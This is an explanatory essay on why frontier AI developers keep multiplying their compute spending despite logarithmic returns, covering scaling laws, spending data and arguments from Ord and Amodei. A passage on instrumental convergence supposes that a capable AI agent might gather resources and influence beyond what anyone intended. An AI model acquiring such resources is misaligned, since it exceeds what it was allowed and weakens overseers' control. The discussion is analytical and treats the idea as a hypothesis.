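# Exponential compute spending by frontier AI developers under logarithmic returns

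## How fast compute spending grows and what question it raises

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Among them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) have the most computing power. Since 2020, the computation used to train a leading language model has grown about fivefold every year. By a common rule of thumb, each doubling of computation adds about the same amount of capability, so a developer that wants steady progress has to keep doubling. So far the developers have done so. People disagree about why they do it, and about whether their conduct is evidence of how a powerful AI agent would treat resources.

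### Compute, loss and capability

A developer trains a language model by running a great deal of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model, until it predicts the next piece of text well. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the process takes, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count about two operations per parameter for each token the model predicts, and four more to work out the adjustments. A model with N parameters that trains on D tokens therefore needs roughly

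C ≈ 6ND

operations. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP on this formula. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶, more than 800 times as much.

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, for customers or for the developer's own research. It now affects how capable models are as well as how much they cost to run. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models do better on hard problems when they use more computation for those steps. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found particularly large gains from this technique in mathematics, software engineering and science.

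Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the resulting base model predicts text it has not seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.3 corresponds to the uncertainty of guessing among ten equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.7 to guessing among five or six.

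Loss is a poor guide to how useful a model is, so researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An ECI point has no meaning outside the index, so "equal gains" in capability are equal only on that scale.

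Scores also rise through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let the same compute yield a more capable model. Epoch AI estimates this progress at about threefold a year, with a range of two to six. At the central estimate, a developer could match last year's model with a third of the compute.

### Scaling laws

The regularities behind all this go back to work at OpenAI. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on anything from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text, and plotted the loss. It fell along a power law, a relation in which multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by the same factor. For compute, divided in the best way between model size and data, they fitted

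L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how one cuts it into tokens. A doubling of compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.050, or 0.966, which is a fall of 3.4 percent. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end, though they noted that the curve would have to flatten somewhere before the loss reached zero.

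They also concluded that developers should use extra compute mostly to build bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. By early 2022 the largest models of the standard design had up to 530 billion parameters, and most of them had been trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

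*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) showed that this split was wrong. The OpenAI team had used one training schedule for every run length, which made training on smaller amounts of text look less effective than it is. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models with schedules matched to run length and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with a quarter of the parameters of Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, and over four times the text. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher and beat it across a wide range of tasks, which makes it a clear example of algorithmic progress.

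For the present subject the more useful result is the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is a floor. Even a perfect predictor could not always know which word a writer will choose next, and this term stands for the uncertainty that remains. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and for finite data. If a developer picks the best N and D for each budget, with C = 6ND as the constraint, the formula reduces to one in compute alone:

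L(C) ≈ 1.69 + 0.64 × (C / 10²¹)^−0.154

Each doubling of compute now removes about a tenth of the remaining distance to the floor, and each tenfold increase removes about 30 percent. Each successive doubling therefore brings a smaller improvement.

"Logarithmic returns" is a looser description of a different quantity, capability scores. These scores often fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. On such a line, every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, with no floor or ceiling. The table compares the two patterns. The losses come from the fitted formula, while the scores are invented and rise ten points with every tenfold increase in compute.

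| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Fall in loss from the row above | Score under logarithmic returns | Gain from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.329 | – | 100 | – |
| 10²² | 2.139 | 0.190 | 110 | 10 |
| 10²³ | 2.005 | 0.134 | 120 | 10 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.911 | 0.094 | 130 | 10 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.845 | 0.066 | 140 | 10 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.799 | 0.046 | 150 | 10 |

The last tenfold increase lowers the loss by about a quarter as much as the first one did, while the score rises as before. The exact losses are not very reliable, because the rows from 10²³ onward lie beyond the models in the fit, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that reconstructed part of the data, cast doubt on the fitted estimates. The formula also doesn't show how loss translates into ability. A fall of 0.05 close to the floor could matter more to a user than a fall of 0.19 far above it, and whether the gain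 in capability per doubling is really constant remains an open question.

Both patterns are diminishing returns in the ordinary economic sense, because each added unit of compute yields less than the one before it. In the logarithmic case, suppose a developer starts with one unit of compute and gains one point with every doubling. The first point requires one additional unit, and the tenth requires 512.

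### The spending record

Developers have paid these rising prices for six years. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Over that period, the compute trend among the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold.

Some of that growth came from better chips and would have happened on a flat budget. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, the two give

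3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

which is close to the observed fivefold growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, then, larger budgets account for more than three quarters of the growth and better value for money for the rest. That split matters for any argument about motive. Cheaper chips fall into a developer's lap, but someone has to decide to spend three and a half times as much as last year.

The numbers fit together partly by luck. The rates for compute and for chips cover different periods, and Epoch AI gives no starting year for the cost figure. Chip performance per dollar also grew unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the 49 percent annual average has a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. In another Epoch AI series, with models going back to 2016, spending on large training runs grows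 only 2.4-fold a year. Combined with the same chip figure, that would explain compute growth of about 3.6-fold a year, well short of fivefold. On either estimate, rising budgets contribute more to compute growth than better chips do.

Part of the rise in cost comes from training runs getting longer, by about 1.4-fold a year. That growth has a limit, because a run much longer than nine months does worse than one that starts later with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI expects frontier developers to reach the limit around 2027. After that, they would need to add chips faster to keep up the same pace of growth.

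Developers spend a small part of their compute budget on the training run that produces a finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. The share for final runs was also small at two much smaller Chinese developers, 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai.

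Total compute spending, which includes inference for paying customers, has also multiplied. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. These totals are harder to interpret than training budgets because buying chips to serve customers who already pay carries a different risk from buying them to train a larger model.

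The largest figures in public debate cover an even broader range of spending. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports estimates by TrendForce, a market research firm, of capital spending by nine cloud companies: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. TrendForce puts the total at $957 billion in 2026, up 106 percent from 2025, and expects it to pass $1.5 trillion in 2027.

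Most of this money does not pay for training frontier models. The cloud companies rent much of their capacity to outside customers, and some use a good deal of it to rank advertisements and social media posts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, for all purposes. Final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. If they took a tenth of all the compute these five developers used, they would account for less than a twentieth of the world total. Counting inference would lower that share, because the OpenAI figure covers only research compute.

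Rising prices also inflate the totals. In August 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated that memory chips would make up 47 percent of the cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, partly because memory had become much more expensive. Capital spending is therefore a weak measure of how much training compute anyone wants, but better evidence of how much room compute has left to grow. Epoch AI points out that once the leading developers are using most of the world's supply of compute, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require capital spending to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.

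### What the spending might be evidence of

The developers' record has drawn attention outside economics because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that artificial agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, including resources. An agent whose goal is to prove theorems and an agent whose goal is to run a shipping line would both do better with more computing power, money and energy. The best-known early proponents of the thesis are the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It is one of the main reasons some researchers expect that a capable AI system might gather resources and influence that nobody meant it to have.

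The thesis concerns what an agent would want, but leaves open how much. This raises the question of whether diminishing returns restrain a goal-directed agent or lead it to multiply its resources. An agent could value compute and still be content with a modest amount if more would hardly help. But if each further improvement requires doubling its compute, an agent determined to keep improving will need an enormous amount.

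Frontier developers are a tempting test case. They pursue something like a goal, they face steeply diminishing returns, and they have shown appetite, in the sense of a sustained choice to keep multiplying the resources they hold. But they also have customers, investors and competitors, and an AI agent might have none of these. Four explanations of their spending are on offer, and more than one of them could be partly right:

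- Logarithmic returns themselves create the appetite, because an actor that wants another equal step of capability must double its resources to get it.
- Logarithmic returns call for restraint, because the gain from each added unit keeps falling while the unit still has to be paid for, and so the cause of the spending must lie elsewhere.
- Commercial value drives the spending, because a somewhat better model is worth so much more to customers that the larger outlay pays, which is roughly how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes the economics.
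- Rivalry drives the spending, because the developers are in a contest where only relative spending counts, and each must keep multiplying its compute as long as the others do.

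## The view that logarithmic returns make an actor multiply its resources

Diminishing returns usually count as a reason to buy less. The appetite argument treats them as a reason to buy more. It has four premises:

1. A frontier developer wants its models to keep improving.
2. There is no level of capability at which it would be satisfied.
3. Each doubling of compute adds the same gain in capability.
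4. So steady improvement requires compute to grow exponentially.

The developer will therefore keep multiplying its compute for as long as others can supply and finance it. Because none of the premises involve customers or rivals, the argument interests people outside economics, though whether it applies to AI systems is a separate question.

The developers' record lends the first two premises some support, because in 2022 there was reason to expect buyers to resist exponential costs. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) studied computer chess, computer Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five, a linear gain in performance took an exponential increase in computing power. Falling chip prices had helped buyers afford much of that increase. Thompson and colleagues argued that once prices stopped falling, buyers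 would face exponential costs and probably refuse to pay them, and progress would slow. Frontier developers have continued to pay, and they have yet to settle at any level of capability.

### Steady additions and steady doublings

Suppose an actor starts with one unit of compute and adds one more every year. In year one it goes from one unit to two, which is a full doubling. In year two it goes from two to three, which is only 0.58 of a doubling. In general its gain in year t is

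log₂((t + 1) / t)

doublings, and by year ten this has shrunk to 0.14. A second actor insists on a full doubling every year, so in year t it has to add 2^(t−1) units.

| Year | Gain from adding one unit (doublings) | Total held | Units needed to gain one doubling | Total held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
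| 10 | 0.14 | 11 | 512 | 1,024 |

After ten years, the second actor has 93 times as much compute as the first but has gained just under three times as much capability.

The gap is just as wide at the developers' actual growth rate. Growing fivefold a year is about 2.3 doublings a year, and over six years it multiplies compute by about 15,600, or 13.9 doublings. A developer that grew fivefold in the first year and then added the same absolute amount every year would have 25 times its original compute after six years, or 4.6 doublings. If the faster pace was worth having, this difference explains why developers have increased their spending exponentially.

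### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord examines these poor returns in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He starts with two charts that OpenAI released with o1, its first reasoning model. One plots o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition for strong high-school students against training compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. Accuracy rises in a straight line in both charts, and because the compute axes are logarithmic, Ord reads this as logarithmic returns. He notes that when the resources needed to solve a problem grow exponentially, computer scientists usually take this as a sign that the problem, or at least the current approach to it, is intractable.

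A second essay by Ord, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), compares such charts with the usual chart of Moore's law, the trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. The Moore's law chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, so enormous growth appears as a straight line and looks modest. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line makes the result look better than it is, because the axis hides how fast the cost is rising. A straight line also doesn't prove that the method is good. Researchers who simply ran a language model up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer also got nearly straight lines, at least between about 20 and 80 percent of problems solved. Outside that range the lines bend, since no model can solve more than all the problems. Premise 3 therefore describes the middle of such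 a curve better than its ends.

Ord finds the same pattern in OpenAI's models. GPT-3 was visibly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but each used about 70 times as much training compute as the one before. He points out that in most of life, people would expect 70 times the resources to produce a perceptible improvement, and would see a constant need for such increases as a sign that things were going badly.

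He then turns to the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, in which loss falls with compute to the power 0.050. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. Accuracy then grows with the twentieth root of compute, which means that the compute required grows with the twentieth power of accuracy:

C = k × a²⁰

Doubling accuracy, for instance by bringing the loss down from 6 to 3, takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. It takes 2¹¹ times as much data and 2¹³ times as many parameters. This growth is slower than exponential, and computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it takes grow as a fixed power of what they want, but they rarely have in mind powers above three.

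The twentieth power depends a good deal on how Ord measures accuracy. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the loss has a floor of 1.69, which represents the unpredictability of the text itself. Ord takes the bend in their curve as a sign of still worse scaling, and on his measure it is, because no amount of compute could halve a loss of 3. But it seems odd to count that unpredictability as a model's error. If one measures the distance to the floor instead, halving it takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times the compute. That is still a large increase, but it is not far from the seventyfold step between GPT generations, so each generation could come close to halving the remaining reducible error.

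Better methods don't change Ord's verdict. A method that cuts the compute for a given result to a third lowers the whole curve of compute requirements by a constant factor without changing its shape, and computer scientists are seldom impressed by that. Ord would be impressed by a method that made performance rise more steeply with compute or reach a higher ceiling.

Ord distinguishes progress over time from progress per dollar. He argues that capability has risen quickly because developers have multiplied their inputs so fast, while each dollar has probably bought less and less of it. He considers the rapid construction of data centres a remarkable feat of logistics, but counts it as a cost. On his account, early believers in scaling such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who were both at OpenAI when the scaling laws appeared, saw how much room there was to increase spending. A big company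 could still afford training runs thousands of times larger than any before them, and the possible benefits, up to replacing more than half of all human labour, could justify the price. Ord adds that models might at some point become good enough to improve themselves.

Forethought's essay therefore supports the third and fourth premises but gives little support to the first two. Ord explains why anyone would keep spending as costs rise so steeply by citing the size of the reward and the money available, neither of which follows from the shape of the cost curve.

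Vladimir Nesov, who comments on AI scaling, has a more compact way of putting the relation. Progress is linear in time, in his formulation, because it is logarithmic in resources that are themselves growing exponentially. In symbols, if capability is a + b × log₂ C, and compute C grows fivefold a year from C₀, then after t years capability is

a + b × log₂ C₀ + 2.3bt

which is a straight line in t. People who expected exponential progress will see a plateau in that line, though there isn't one. The formula also gives the price of a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. A developer whose training compute grew only that fast would gain 1.3 doublings a year, a little over half of today's 2.3.

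In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord argues that gains from exponentially growing inputs can last only for a limited time. He predicts an appreciable slowdown from 2027, though he allows that a new way of using compute might replace the present ones. Nesov argues that cheaper chips will still increase compute after budgets stop growing, so progress will slow without stopping.

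### Computer chips

Other industries have also sustained steady progress by steadily increasing their research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, productivity must have fallen in proportion. For Moore's law, they found that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chipmakers responded to falling returns by doing much more research, as the view that logarithmic returns make an actor multiply its resources would predict.

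They multiplied their resources far more slowly than AI developers do, however. An eighteenfold increase over about 45 years is between 6 and 7 percent a year, so the number of researchers doubled about once a decade, while frontier training compute doubles every five months. The returns differ too. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the study, counts about 25 doublings of density since the early 1970s. If effort rose eighteenfold over those 25 steps, each step needed about 12 percent more researchers than the last, compared with 100 percent more compute per step under logarithmic returns.

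Equitable Growth also objects to measuring research productivity by percentage growth. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as it was originally, and the next doubling adds another 32 million times the original density, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people than the first doubling did. Measured by absolute density, each researcher achieves well over a million times as much as in 1970, and ideas have become much easier to find. Research productivity has fallen only if equal percentage growth is the natural thing to expect, which Equitable Growth considers an odd assumption. Premise 3 depends on a similar choice of scale.

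The history of the chip industry cannot show that falling returns make companies want more resources, because the industry was also competitive and profitable throughout. Chris Mack, an engineer who spent his career on the printing of chips, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that the trend became a self-fulfilling prophecy because companies saw its value and feared falling behind their competitors. Scientific American's *Moore's Law* calls the trend the industry's marching order and credits chip sales, about $315 billion in 2012, with drawing research out of universities and into products. Chips are therefore an equally good precedent for the view that AI spending comes from commercial value or rivalry.

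Chipmakers also put fewer components on a chip than they could when adding more wasn't worthwhile. When Gordon Moore first described the trend in 1965, he counted the number of components that minimized the cost of each one, which was lower than the number that would physically fit. According to Mack, manufacturers could economically put more than 10 billion transistors on a logic chip by 2015, but only a few products came close to that number.

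### Chess and weather forecasting

Thompson and colleagues include two fields where profit matters less, which helps separate an appetite for compute from the pursuit of profit. The two fields support different conclusions.

The US weather agency, NOAA, has no shareholders and no market share to defend. Tenfold more computing power lowers the error of its three-day temperature forecasts by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit, and the agency increased its computing power by about half every year from 1956 to 2017. The error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. NOAA thus met logarithmic returns with exponential growth without market pressure, which is the kind of example that would support the appetite argument. It is less clear that NOAA sacrificed much to do so. Thompson and colleagues estimate that computing for chess became cheaper at a rate similar to that of NOAA's growth. If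 the price of computing for forecasts fell as fast, a fairly flat budget could have bought most of the growth. They write that costs rose by orders of magnitude over long stretches in all five fields, but they had too little data on the price of forecasting systems to plot it. NOAA's users also gain a great deal from better forecasts, which one estimate values at $31.5 billion a year.

Chess is a harder case for the argument, because premise 2 stopped being true there after about forty years. A tenfold increase in computing power adds about 242 points of Elo, the rating that chess players use. This gain stayed nearly constant from the beginner-level programs of the 1950s to the superhuman ones of 2019. Spending on hardware rose until 1996 and 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and then fell. Programs kept getting stronger, but their makers now preferred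 cheaper machines. The returns to compute had not changed, but the makers had wanted to beat the champion, and once they had done so, they stopped paying more for the next 242 points.

### Where the pace comes from

The appetite argument relies on a small shift in wording. Premise 1 is that the developer wants its models to *keep* improving, but premise 4 is about *steady* improvement. The actor that adds one unit a year keeps improving forever and will eventually pass any level, since it gains its nth doubling after 2ⁿ − 1 years. It is never satisfied, and it faces logarithmic returns. The first three premises are true of it, even though it adds to its resources each year instead of multiplying them.

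An actor that adds a fixed amount of resources each year improves slowly. If that amount equals its starting resources, its tenth doubling takes 1,023 years, compared with ten years for an actor that doubles its resources annually. Logarithmic returns lead to exponential demand only if the actor also wants a certain rate of improvement and will pay whatever that rate costs. This is a further goal, and the returns determine only the cost of pursuing it. The goal could come from a deadline, impatience, customers who expect a better model every few months, or a competitor that will have one.

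A developer that wanted only as much capability as possible, as soon as possible, would take all the compute it could get under any returns that stayed above zero, however quickly they diminished. A defender of the argument might assume such a developer instead of appealing to steadiness, but then the logarithm would no longer explain the developer's behavior. A developer that also cares about something else has to weigh each gain against its cost, and may settle on a finite amount of compute.

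AI developers would make progress even on a flat budget, because chips get cheaper and methods get better. Much of the benefit of spending more is therefore a faster rate of progress. Ord is right that a single improvement in methods only shifts the cost curve, but a threefold improvement every year, Epoch AI's central estimate, is equivalent to 1.6 doublings of compute a year without any more chips. Together with the 1.49-fold yearly gain in computing per dollar, it gives about 4.5-fold growth in effective compute, or 2.2 doublings a year, while a developer that also raises its budget on the present trend gets about 3.9. On these figures, a developer that froze its spending would keep a little over half of its pace. The true share is probably lower, because researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments, and a frozen budget would slow them down.

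OpenAI attributes the pace of its spending to demand. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, writes in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that "the objective is not to build the most infrastructure" and that new capacity should respond to credible demand. A company that needs investors has good reason to say this whatever its motives, but OpenAI also gives figures. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes a cycle in which compute improves the models, better models bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. Its graphs show compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year. Ord doubts that the extra compute causes the extra revenue, and in his exchange with readers he suggests that revenue may instead determine how much compute OpenAI can afford. If he is right, the graphs are consistent with a developer that matches its purchases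 to demand, but equally consistent with one that wants unlimited compute, since that developer would also spend whatever it earned.

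## The view that logarithmic returns call for restraint

A developer that weighs each gain against its cost will stop buying compute at some point. If its returns are logarithmic, that point is easy to calculate, and the resulting budget doesn't grow from year to year.

### The best purchase

Suppose that C units of compute are worth a ln C dollars a year to a developer, where a is a constant, and that each unit costs p dollars. The developer's net benefit is

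a ln C − pC

One more unit adds a/C to the benefit and p to the bill. It pays to keep buying while a/C is larger than p, and to stop when the two are equal:

C = a / p

Total spending is then pC = a, whatever the price of compute.

A doubling of compute is worth a × ln 2, or 0.69a, so the best budget, a, is about 1.44 times the value of a doubling. If a doubling is worth $693 million, the developer should spend $1 billion. Raising the budget from $500 million to $1 billion costs $500 million and brings in $693 million, a net gain of $193 million. Raising it again to $2 billion costs another $1 billion and brings in the same $693 million, a net loss of $307 million.

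If chips get cheaper by a factor of 1.49 a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the developer buys 1.49 times as much compute and spends the same amount. Better methods don't change spending either. If they make each unit of compute three times as effective, the benefit becomes a ln(3C), which equals a ln C plus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect how much compute to buy.

The cost of training has in fact risen 3.5-fold a year. For the formula to produce that growth, a would also have to rise 3.5-fold a year, making a doubling of compute worth 43 times as much after three years. Logarithmic returns don't explain why a would rise. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls the industry a classic case of the Jevons paradox, in which compute gets cheaper but usage grows fast enough to raise total spending. That can't happen with a logarithmic benefit and a constant a, because usage grows exactly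 as fast as the price falls.

Logarithmic value can be reconciled with the spending record in one good way. The formula gives the budget a developer should eventually reach, and developers may still be below it. Suppose the best budget, a, is $500 billion, but investors will trust the developer with only $500 million at first. The developer should then grow as fast as its investors allow, and at 3.5-fold a year it would take five and a half years to reach its best budget. Until then, its spending would look the same as that of a developer with no limit. But a developer so far below its best budget would find an extra dollar of compute worth much more than a dollar, and the head of one frontier developer describes the industry's choices rather differently.

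### Amodei's middling fraction

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that logarithmic returns call for restraint. Amodei expects AI systems with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners within a few years, and Patel asked why a company that believes this would hold back on compute.

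Amodei answered partly with a toy model of the industry, stressing that the numbers were not Anthropic's. A company spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half of it serves customers and brings in $150 billion of revenue, and the other half goes to training. The company makes a profit of $50 billion. Patel objected that the 50 percent share for training was arbitrary, and that a company making fast progress should raise it. Amodei replied that raising it to 70 percent would increase training compute by a factor of only 1.4. Under log-linear returns, each dollar of the extra $20 billion would be worth much less, and the company might do better to spend the money on serving customers or hiring better engineers. He concluded that logarithmic returns lead a company to devote a middling fraction of its business to training, "not 5%, not 95%".

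In his example, a factor of 1.4 is about half a doubling. Each dollar of serving compute brings in three dollars of revenue, so moving $20 billion from serving to training gives up $60 billion and turns the $50 billion profit into a $10 billion loss. The move makes sense only if half a doubling is worth more than $60 billion. A company in this model makes a profit as long as the share of compute it spends on training is smaller than its gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after paying for serving compute (two thirds in this example).

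Patel then suggested that even a diminished return on another genius could be quite high. In the formula, this means a very large value of *a*, which would justify a very large budget, but one that stays constant over time.

Amodei also gave reasons for devoting a middling fraction of compute to training that have little to do with logarithms. A company that put all its compute into training would have no revenue and couldn't raise money for next year's compute, while one that never trained another model would fall behind and lose its customers. These reasons rule out the extremes under almost any pattern of returns, so what the logarithm adds is a separate question.

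### The share that logarithmic returns imply

Suppose a developer has B units of compute and puts a share s of them into training. The rest serve customers, and the revenue from each serving unit rises with the logarithm of training compute. If the unit is the smallest training run that yields a saleable model, then the logarithm is zero at that threshold, and revenue is proportional to

(1 − s)B × ln(sB)

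A larger s gives a better model but leaves less compute to serve it with. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the best share:

s = 1 / (1 + ln(sB))

| Training compute as a multiple of the threshold | Logarithm | Best share for training |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 3 | 25% |
| 148 | 5 | 17% |
| 22,000 | 10 | 9% |

The best share falls as the developer grows. If training compute grows fivefold a year, its natural logarithm rises by 1.6 a year, so a developer that starts at 25 percent should drop to 9 percent in a little over four years. Amodei's 50 percent is right only for a developer whose training compute is less than three times the minimum needed for a product anyone would buy.

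A power law behaves differently. If revenue per serving unit rises with training compute to the power b, total revenue is proportional to (1 − s)B × (sB)^b, and the best share is

s = b / (1 + b)

at every scale. An exponent of one third gives 25 percent permanently. A permanent half requires an exponent of one, which means that doubling the training compute doubles what customers pay for each unit of service. There would be no diminishing returns in that case. A stable, large share for training therefore needs something more than logarithmic value.

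Anthropic has spent a large share of its compute budget on research and development, and there is no sign of that share falling. Using press reports of the company's projections, Epoch AI estimates that its 2025 compute spending was $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference, or about 60 to 40. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of that year and estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. The two splits come from different accounts, so the apparent rise in the research share may not be real. Still, revenue in that half-year was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and on Amodei's account, unexpectedly strong demand should have reduced the research share.

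Counting only final training runs, not experiments, would bring OpenAI's 2024 share below a tenth, which could fit the formula. Someone defending the formula could argue for this count, but experiments also make models better, and Amodei's fraction covers research in general.

Growth is a better defence of a large research share. A developer pays for training about a year before the resulting model earns anything. Suppose it spends $1 on training for every $3 on serving over the life of each model, which is the 25 percent case. If its business grows fourfold a year, then each year it serves one model while training another four times as large. It therefore spends $4 on training for every $3 on serving, which puts training at 57 percent of the total, close to Anthropic's split. So logarithmic value is compatible with a large research share, but only in a company that is already multiplying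 its spending for some other reason.

The fraction argument doesn't limit the total, either. In this model, doubling B more than doubles revenue, because the developer serves twice as much and also has a better AI model to serve. Amodei's claim is about a fraction of the business, and a fixed fraction grows tenfold when the business does. The model doesn't account for whether customers will buy all that service, which is the uncertainty Amodei worries about most.

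### The danger of buying too much

Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years when Amodei spoke to Patel, and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Developers have to reserve or build data centres a year or two ahead, so Amodei had to choose Anthropic's compute for 2027 before he knew that year's revenue. Another two years of tenfold growth would bring revenue to $1 trillion a year, and he could have ordered compute to match, at $1 trillion a year for five years. But he said that if revenue then reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy, and that growth of only fivefold a year, or a one-year delay, would leave a much larger shortfall.

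The table applies the economics of Amodei's toy model to both purchases. The smaller purchase is $300 billion of compute, half of which goes to training, so it can support at most $450 billion of revenue. The larger purchase can meet the demand in every row.

| Demand at the end of 2027, per year | Result with $1 trillion of compute | Result with $300 billion of compute |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion (tenfold growth) | break even | $150 billion profit |
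| $800 billion | $200 billion loss | $150 billion profit |
| $250 billion (fivefold growth) | $750 billion loss | $50 billion loss |
| $100 billion (tenfold growth, a year late) | $900 billion loss | $200 billion loss |

The table leaves out any gains the bigger buyer gets from better models. Amodei asked Patel whether spending $1 trillion a year would bring substantially more than spending $300 billion, and Patel answered that it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Without that competitor, the bigger buyer's advantage is what it gains from about 1.7 more doublings of spending.

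Logarithmic returns make overbuying compute worse than underbuying it by the same factor. If C units of compute bring a benefit of a ln C, a developer that buys a tenth of the best amount ends up 1.4a below the best result, while one that buys ten times the best amount ends up 6.7a below it. Uncertainty about a would not by itself make a developer hold back. A developer seeking the highest average result would buy as if a had its average value, and even a modest chance of trillions in revenue would raise that average a lot. The risk of bankruptcy does give developers a reason to hold back, because a bankrupt company can't make up its losses in a better year.

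Amodei said that Anthropic had bought enough compute to do well if demand was strong, but not enough for another year of tenfold growth, and that things would have to go pretty badly before it was in financial trouble. He had the impression that some competitors hadn't done the calculations.

### Building up in steps

The same uncertainty might explain why developers have spread the build-up over years. If they were confident that a thousand times more compute would pay for itself, they would have reason to order it at once. One economic model, GATE, implies that the world should already be investing $25 trillion in AI. Epoch AI considers that result dubious and argues that investors who are unsure of the returns will scale up in smaller steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the results of each step before paying for the next. An investor who goes straight to a thousandfold increase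 and is wrong wastes about a hundred times as much as one who stops after the first tenfold step. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 illustrates such a check. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI discontinued the model even though its technical improvements were consistent with the scaling laws. They also warn that if today's investments fail to produce revenue, companies may sharply cut spending on scaling, which would slow the fivefold annual growth in training compute.

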